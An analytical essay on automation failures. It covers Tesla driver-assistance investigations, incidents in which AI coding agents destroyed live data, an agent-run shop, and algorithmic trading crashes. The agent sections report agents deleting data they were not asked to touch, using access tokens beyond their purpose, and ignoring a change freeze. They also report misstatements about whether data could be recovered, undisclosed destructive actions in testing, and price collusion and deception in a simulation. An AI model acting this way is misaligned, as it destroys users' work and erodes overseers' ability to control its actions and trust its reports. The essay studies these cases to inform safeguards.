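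Four months later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from crashes after the update and from the agency's own tests of updated cars. Twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because in a fleet of two million cars some drivers would have crashed even if the update had made them far more attentive. A stronger objection is that part of the remedy worked only if the owner chose to turn it on, and the driver could easily turn it off again. The drivers who most need this safeguard may be the least likely to use it.

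In the Benavides case, a Florida jury decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot. Digital Trends reports that the award was about $243 million and that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury's decision fits the regulator's view that a system's design can contribute to a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. But the case covers only one crash, so it can't show how often such crashes happen.

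### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also drive on city streets. Despite the name, it is a driver-assistance system that a person has to watch. It relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's FSD seems not to have coped with poor visibility. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras could no longer see well or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The regulator suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

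Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because an operator may not notice a gradual decline until it is too late. In these crashes, the car seemed to be driving normally until just before impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or did not know that they were responsible for stepping in. Even a driver who is watching the road can miss a failure that isn't obvious, so complacency may not be the whole explanation.

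In March 2026 the regulator upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. The regulator must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). A separate investigation, begun in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations involving FSD.

Recent crashes still raise the question of whether drivers are watching the road. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though they had not confirmed that the system was active. Tesla now uses a cabin camera to track the driver's face and eyes, but this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes, according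 to the owner's manual, as reported by Digital Trends. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also weakened the message that drivers must pay attention. Asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he said they could, depending on the traffic.

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about the crashes. Without mileage data, these counts also cannot show whether FSD has become more or less dangerous.

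### Why miles per crash do not settle the matter

Tesla publishes its own figures for miles driven per crash, with and without its driver-assistance technology, but they leave the effect of Autopilot uncertain.

One difficulty is that Tesla doesn't count every crash. According to NHTSA, it typically counts those that set off an airbag or another explosive-triggered safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla also doesn't learn of every severe crash, because the car needs a phone signal and a working antenna to report it. These omissions would not bias the comparison if Tesla missed the same share of crashes with and without Autopilot, but that is an assumption.

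The mix of roads can bias the comparison between assisted and manual driving much more. Suppose, as an invented example, that people crash 0.5 times per million miles on freeways and twice per million miles on other roads, and that a driver-assistance system makes no difference on either. If 90% of the system's miles are on freeways, it will have 0.65 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of manual miles are on freeways, manual driving will have 1.55. The system will appear to cut crashes by 58% although it prevents none. Drivers may also switch it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, which leaves the hardest miles in the manual total.

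Handovers also make crashes harder to count. If a driver grabs the wheel two seconds before an impact, the system is off when the car crashes but may still have caused the crash. For the FSD investigation, NHTSA counts any relevant crash in which the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand. A company that used a much shorter window would report fewer crashes for the same driving.

Even a perfect count would measure the driver and the system together. In the table of invented systems, the weak system goes 10,000 miles between uncaught failures only because its driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, so its record wouldn't show how it would do alone. The crash records of driverless taxis don't have this problem.

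A fairer test of partial automation would compare crashes per mile with the system on and off, on similar roads, in similar conditions and with similar drivers. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is part of the data this test needs. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA had found a defect by examining individual crashes and asking whether an attentive driver could have avoided them, rather than by simply comparing crash rates. Its finding is good evidence that the design allowed preventable crashes, but it doesn't rule out that Autopilot prevented others.

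### Assistance that leaves the driver in charge

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles. The driver steers and controls the speed, and the system steps in only when a collision is close. Harm per mile then depends on how often the driver makes a dangerous mistake and on the chance that the system fails to compensate. A better system lowers that chance and gives the driver little reason to stop watching, because the car still goes off the road if nobody steers. A machine, which does not get bored, takes on the tedious job of waiting for a rare event.

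Uber's Volvo came with such a brake, but Uber had switched it off for testing. The NTSB cites possible interference between the two sets of radar, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe put more weight on competitive pressure. When Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds of up to 37 mph. In some respects, the much simpler factory system was better at avoiding collisions than the software that had replaced it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's brake on.

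Track tests show that emergency braking can prevent a crash like the one in Tempe, but they don't measure how many crashes it prevents in ordinary traffic. The case for emergency braking also depends on it doing only a small part of the driving. If drivers came to rely on it to stop the car at every red light, they could become complacent about it too.

A system can automate much of a task and still leave some of the work to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and they tracked more accurately than under manual control. Some driver-assistance systems share steering with the driver in a similar way. The competitors' cars that NHTSA compared with Tesla's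 let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane-centring without further action. Tesla's Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustments and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

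## How an agent's mistake becomes lost data or lost money

An agent's mistake destroys data only if the agent has the access to carry it out, nobody stops it in time, and nobody can undo it afterwards. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 met all three conditions for a while, and the company's founder and its cloud provider have both published accounts of it.

### The PocketOS deletion, link by link

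Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's software. It tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. A more competent agent might have corrected the credentials or asked for help. Narrower permissions and recoverable deletion limit the consequences of a bad decision like this one, but they don't make it less likely.

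The agent apparently guessed what the deletion would affect, and greater competence would have helped most here. An agent that checked what used the volume, or read Railway's documentation, would probably have discovered the mistake.

The agent found an access token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

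A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, however badly the agent guessed. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes might not have, because they are limited to certain projects or environments. He mentions limits on particular actions only for outside apps that a user authorises. If Crane needed to change domains on the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live volume.

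The deletion took a single request, with no confirmation step. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. The same delay there would have prevented nearly all the harm, because Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway has since added the delay.

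In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread from eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume and losing live data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. An undo period would have helped this customer too, but a more careful agent would not have, because the customer made the mistake.

Railway stored the backups with the volume, so they disappeared too, and Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

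Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the message in which Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, but that describes only the first days after the deletion. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and the accounting work that followed.

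Press accounts also disagree about how the deletion began. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), PocketOS had given the agent access to Railway, and the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. Crane mentions no such instruction and says the agent found the token by itself. If Crane is right, the agent overreached as well as making a mistake, because it used a token meant for something else.

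### The same links in other cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system, and the agent had this instruction but ignored it. An instruction alone doesn't remove an agent's ability to write to the database.

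A year later, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost files soon after the company released GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, wrote that OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that the model had tried to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then deleted the real personal folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can touch) and without an automatic review of risky actions.

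Also in July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, explains how the agent confused the live database with a disposable one. It ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds for the comparison, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the old instructions it used for rebuilding didn't include them. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

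The agent never issued an explicit delete command, so a person approving its commands might have seen only a harmless comparison. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. He has a point, since a tool should check that a database is disposable before emptying it. But the post belongs to a series promoting Prisma's next product, and the loss still required the agent to supply the wrong address.

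In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent treated junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's version history, and the developer had no remote copy.

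The loss of a Swedish television season, reported in October 2026, may not have been an AI agent's mistake. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent erased the edited season of *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. That phrase could include a person giving an agent too much access, but TV4's programme director had already denied that an AI agent acted independently. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, and The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 postponed the premiere from November to 2027 so that editors could start again.

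The table gives a rough judgement of whether each remedy would have prevented lasting loss.

| Case | More competent agent | Narrower permission | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unclear, as it ignored an order | Yes, by blocking changes during the freeze | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Probably | Yes, with a token for domains only | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, with a sandbox | Yes, with a recent backup |
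| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, with read-only access | Yes, with a complete backup |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, with access to test files only | Yes, with a remote copy |
| Television season, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Most of these agents treated something live as disposable, a factual mistake that a more competent agent should make less often. But the owners could have prevented most of the losses without a better agent. Narrower permissions would block some useful work, because that work requires changes to live data. Backups don't interfere with that work, but they can't make up for the hours a business spends offline.

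### What an agent's confession is worth

After several of these deletions, the agent wrote an explanation that sounded like a confession. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked. The model generates these explanations when someone asks it what happened. It can usually see the commands it ran, so it may describe them accurately. But it has no record of what caused it to choose them, and a question that assumes guilt makes an apology likely.

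An agent's statements about whether data can be recovered can be unreliable. In the Replit case, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data.

Rerunning the agent gives better evidence of why it deleted the volume than its confession does. Developers can restore the agent to the point just before the deletion, let it continue many times, and count how often it deletes the volume. They can then add a sentence explaining that the live and test environments share the volume, and rerun it. If the deletions stop, the agent probably did guess wrong about the volume, but if they continue, its explanation is wrong or incomplete.

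The people involved also have their own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, which placed much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Railway wanted to reassure its customers. The account of the 48,000 files comes from a single Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Most of the other cases also began as posts, but the GPT-5.6 deletions are more credible than the rest because OpenAI confirmed them.

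Incident databases make these reports easier to find but don't verify them all. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* relays technology investor Matt Shumer's account that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in his personal folder. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), has a summary labelled as AI-generated. Neither entry gives the number of sessions in which the model deleted nothing by mistake, so readers can't calculate an error rate from either.

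Cloud providers could produce a better count. Railway lets customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, and each reversal creates a record. If Railway also recorded whether a person or an agent had requested each deletion, it could compare the share of agents' deletions that customers reversed with the share of people's. This would miss mistakes that nobody noticed in time, but it would include the uneventful deletions that never reach the news.

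### Measured rates of destructive actions

AI companies have begun to test how often their models destroy data. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for three models on a test of destructive actions in live systems.

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

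The rate fell about 31-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. If p fell by as much in ordinary work, that would offset a large rise in use. But the tests use situations chosen to elicit destructive actions, so Opus 4.5's 25% failure rate doesn't mean that it destroyed something in a quarter of real sessions.

Another test showed a smaller improvement. Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions that contained destructive actions, restarted them from an earlier point and let a model continue. An AI judge then decided whether the next action was destructive. *Claude Code*, from the same set of notes, gives rates of roughly 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6 and 15% to 25% for Mythos Preview. That is a two- or threefold reduction, compared with a tenfold reduction between the same models on the other test. These sessions were harder because at least one model had already gone wrong in each. The two results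 differ so much that it is risky to apply either to everyday work.

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that OpenAI's models also improved their score for avoiding destructive actions, from 66% to 76% and then to 88% with GPT-5.3-Codex. The failure rate therefore fell from 34% to 12%. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that cause data loss.

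These results don't isolate the effect of capability, because developers train models specifically to avoid destroying data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to reverse changes its user had made. Anthropic found several cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview took destructive actions without disclosing them, and none in the final version. The versions were probably similar in general skill, so much of that improvement likely came from further training in how to behave.

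Newer models have not always improved on older ones. Anthropic reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions from Claude Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5 behaved less well overall than the company's more capable recent models. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5 scores slightly worse on overall behaviour than the older Mythos Preview, and still sometimes takes destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggests that Mythos 5 represents these actions as violations while it takes them, so better knowledge of databases would not prevent a deletion of this kind.

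Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that in OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 took "severity level 3" actions more often than the earlier GPT-5.5. These are actions that users would not expect and would object to, including deleting data without approval, switching off monitoring and sending sensitive information to unauthorised services. Because the category is this broad, the increase doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 deleted more data.

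### Why deletions continue with stronger models

Crane anticipated the reply that he should have used a better model, and pointed out that he had used the most expensive one available, with explicit safety rules. His case shows that a leading model can still make this mistake and that written rules do not reliably prevent it. Later reports describe similar mistakes by newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger claims that GPT-6 Sol damaged a server it should only have restarted, at a cost of more than $10,000. Nobody seems to have verified the claim.

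If use of agents grows as fast as their error rate falls, the number of incidents stays the same, so continued news reports of such cases don't show that agents are as error-prone as before.

News reports about the newest models also tend to involve their most autonomous settings. Shumer was using a high-autonomy mode of Codex, and the Opus 5 developer had let the agent run commands on the live database without approving each one. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes software developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a live database to GPT-5.6 Sol, as saying that no earlier model had ever done this to him. GPT-5.6 may have been worse than its predecessors, which OpenAI's simulations make plausible. But Lemos was using full-access mode, so his experience alone can't show whether the model or the access he gave it made the difference.

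Having the agent ask before each action doesn't always work either. Crane cites a December 2025 case where a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in the software meant to enforce the agent's planning mode. A better model would have been more likely to obey, but that safeguard is meant to work even when the model disobeys.

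OpenAI used both approaches to deal with the GPT-5.6 deletions. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before carrying it out, which lowers u. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI also lowered p by telling the model not to reuse system settings such as HOME and by adding safety training against destructive behaviour. If reports of deletions become rarer, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes a statement in which Sottiaux had called the incidents extremely rare, but the statement included no rate against which to measure the improvement.

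### Mistakes with money

A payment is usually easier to limit than a deletion. An owner can cap an agent's spending at $50 by putting only that much in its account, but few owners know in advance what a database is worth. Owners can also return many purchases.

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him first, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase. A more competent agent would have understood that finding eggs doesn't mean buying them. A payment system that required Fowler's approval would also have stopped the order, even if the agent misunderstood.

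An agent running a business can lose money in a different way, through many small bad decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When staff asked for tungsten cubes as a joke, the agent bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. It let customers talk it into discounts, and turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

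An undo period would have done little for this shop because no single sale was disastrous, but better judgement would have helped with nearly every sale. Results improved when Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and by the end of 2025 the shop rarely had a week with a loss. But Anthropic had also given the agent better tools, such as an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The company considered these checks one of the most effective changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

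The agent also remained easy to manipulate. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and the shop lost more than $1,000. Strangers with a financial motive would probably try harder than friendly colleagues who want a free snack.

Simulations make models easier to compare because every model can face the same market with the same tools. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, 46% more than the previous best of $5,478. This is good evidence that more capable models lose less of their owner's money through poor pricing and planning, at least where no real person is trying to cheat them.

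However, profit doesn't measure the harm to anyone other than the agent's owner. Opus 4.6 also colluded on prices, deceived others and made false claims during these tests. In a real market, some of the extra profit from such behaviour would come from customers and suppliers, so their losses could grow while the owner's shrank.

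## Whether trading crashes came from faulty programs or from their interaction

In a market, one program's trades change the prices that other programs act on, so prices can collapse even when no program makes a mistake. Improving each program may not prevent this kind of crash. A crash caused by one faulty program is a harm that shrinks as capability grows, because a better program would have avoided it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the crash would still have happened if every program had done its own job well.

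A trading program works well if it does what a careful owner would want in that day's conditions, so one that exactly follows a bad instruction works badly. A crash can also have both causes, because a faulty program may start a fall in prices that sound programs then deepen.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar distinction in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a component failure accident, a part fails and the consequences follow in an order the designers could have expected. In a system accident, several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He expected them where the parts of a system affect one another in many hidden ways (interactive complexity) and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in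 (tight coupling). Electronic markets have both properties, but Perrow offered no scale for measuring either one, so his theory can't predict how often a market will crash. His system accidents also begin with failures, whereas the test above allows for a crash in which nothing failed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

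Knight's router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter of filled shares to determine when to stop sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

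In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no working counter to stop it.

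Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold but didn't own.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The main risk monitor depended on people watching it and didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when Knight exceeded it. On average, Knight took on more than $2 million of new positions every second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the orders almost at once. Technicians looked for the fault while the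 router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg there too.

The Knight incident clearly came from a faulty program, because a working router would have filled the 212 orders and stopped. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% and Knight's own trades made up over half the volume. Other firms' programs traded with Knight, but the fault didn't depend on how they responded.

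Perrow might still have seen a system accident inside the firm. Moving the counter, reusing the flag and missing a server during installation were each harmless alone, and the loss occurred only because of all three together. Whether the crash came from one faulty component or from an interaction therefore depends on where we draw the component's boundary. When deciding whether to let a system trade, it is most useful to treat everything one owner controls as a single component. Knight owned every part involved and could have found the fault by testing its router. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

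The probability of error per order, p, may have been tiny over the router's life. The disaster came from the other factors, since nothing caught the errors and the router had no effective trading limit. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in a live market. It fixed that fault but did not review its controls more broadly.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

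On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down that day. By 2:30 p.m., the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

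| Time (p.m., Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
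| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:45–3:00 | Prices of some individual shares and funds collapse, and most then recover |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and keep their holdings small. When the fund's program sold them contracts, they soon resold the contracts, often to one another.

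The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as volume rose. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but here much of it came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

A simplified model shows when this feedback becomes dangerous. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times, including the original sale, before somebody keeps it. Selling S contracts then adds *k*S to the volume, and the program responds by selling another 0.09*k*S. If *k* is below about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), each round of extra selling is smaller than the last and the selling dies down. Above 11, each round is larger, and the selling speeds up until the order is complete. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their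 holdings. Not all of those contracts came from the fund, so 135 is not an estimate of *k*, but it shows that volume was much larger than real demand.

By the time of the five-second pause, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers arrived. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

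Meanwhile, a second crisis was developing in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after an extreme price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. After checking, some offered worse prices and others left the market. Some orders could then be filled only at stub quotes, absurd prices that firms post to satisfy a duty to keep quoting, so some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The SEC's chair testified that month that more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares, had temporarily lost over half their value.

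Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. This reduced the lasting harm, but the prospect of cancellation had given firms a reason to withdraw from the market, because a firm that buys shares and resells them can be left with an unwanted position if an exchange cancels only one of the two trades.

### Competing explanations

The CFTC and SEC say that the fund's sale set off the crash and that other programs' responses made it so severe. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) agreed that there was no single culprit and stressed how the disruption spread between linked markets.

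Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), tested whether these firms had behaved unusually, using records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and held. Accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping small holdings counted as intermediaries, and the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices moved.

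The high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded as prices fell. On ordinary days they tended to sell just before a small price drop, and did the same during the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The slower intermediaries, whom the team calls market makers, did change how they traded.

On this evidence, the high-frequency programs did not malfunction. They did their usual job of profiting from brief price movements without holding much risk. They may still have made the fall worse, because they sold about 2,000 contracts during it, but Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim either way. The fall lasted less than 14 minutes, so the test might have missed a modest change in the programs' behaviour. The official report agrees with this research but used an early version of it, so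 it is not independent confirmation.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) put more weight on the splitting of trade between venues. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarize their argument, the usual link between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that follows the same index, may have broken down. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the fund, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell the fund, which brings in buyers from the stock market. Without arbitrageurs, E-mini sellers have to find enough buyers within the E-mini market. This fits the official report's finding that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough in the last seconds before the pause.

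Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the fund sold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price. Their finding makes it harder to argue that the program was not at fault.

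In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with 22 counts of fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included the use of spoofing algorithms, and he had placed orders for thousands of E-mini contracts shortly before the crash. Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, to make other traders believe many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. To the extent that they did, the harm came from a program that worked as its owner intended, and a more skilled spoofer would do more damage.

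### What was bad design and what was interaction

The fund's choice of program was incompetent. In an earlier sale, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In 2010 it sold as many in 20 minutes. The fund had already used a better method, so preventing the crash did not require a technical advance.

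A slower sale would probably have prevented the crash in futures. Between 2:32 and 2:45, large sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while large buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 of those contracts. At its earlier pace, it would have sold about 3,000 in the same 13 minutes, and sales and purchases would have roughly balanced. This calculation is rough, since some buyers may have bought only because the price had dropped.

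The last part of the fall was fast more because the programs interacted than because either was faulty. The high-frequency traders had good reason to keep their holdings small, and the fund's program sold more in response to their trading, creating a spiral that neither program would have produced alone.

Interaction mattered even more in individual shares. It is prudent for a single firm to stop trading when prices make no sense, but when many firms stopped at once, they removed the buyers that everyone had counted on in their risk calculations. Programs that were better at protecting their owners might have withdrawn faster.

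The test gives a mixed result for the day as a whole. If every program had done its job well, this crash probably would not have happened on 6 May, but the market would have been just as fragile. Ten funds could have caused the same imbalance by each selling a tenth as much at a pace that was reasonable for one seller.

### Later episodes

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. A joint report by US agencies found no single cause. This suggests that the swing came from interaction between trading programs, though the investigators may have missed a fault in one of them.

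Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day of 7 October 2016, then recovered much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements blamed a combination of factors, including thin trading at that hour, automatic selling as the price passed certain levels, and dealers withdrawing from the market. This also suggests that the crash came from interaction rather than a faulty program.

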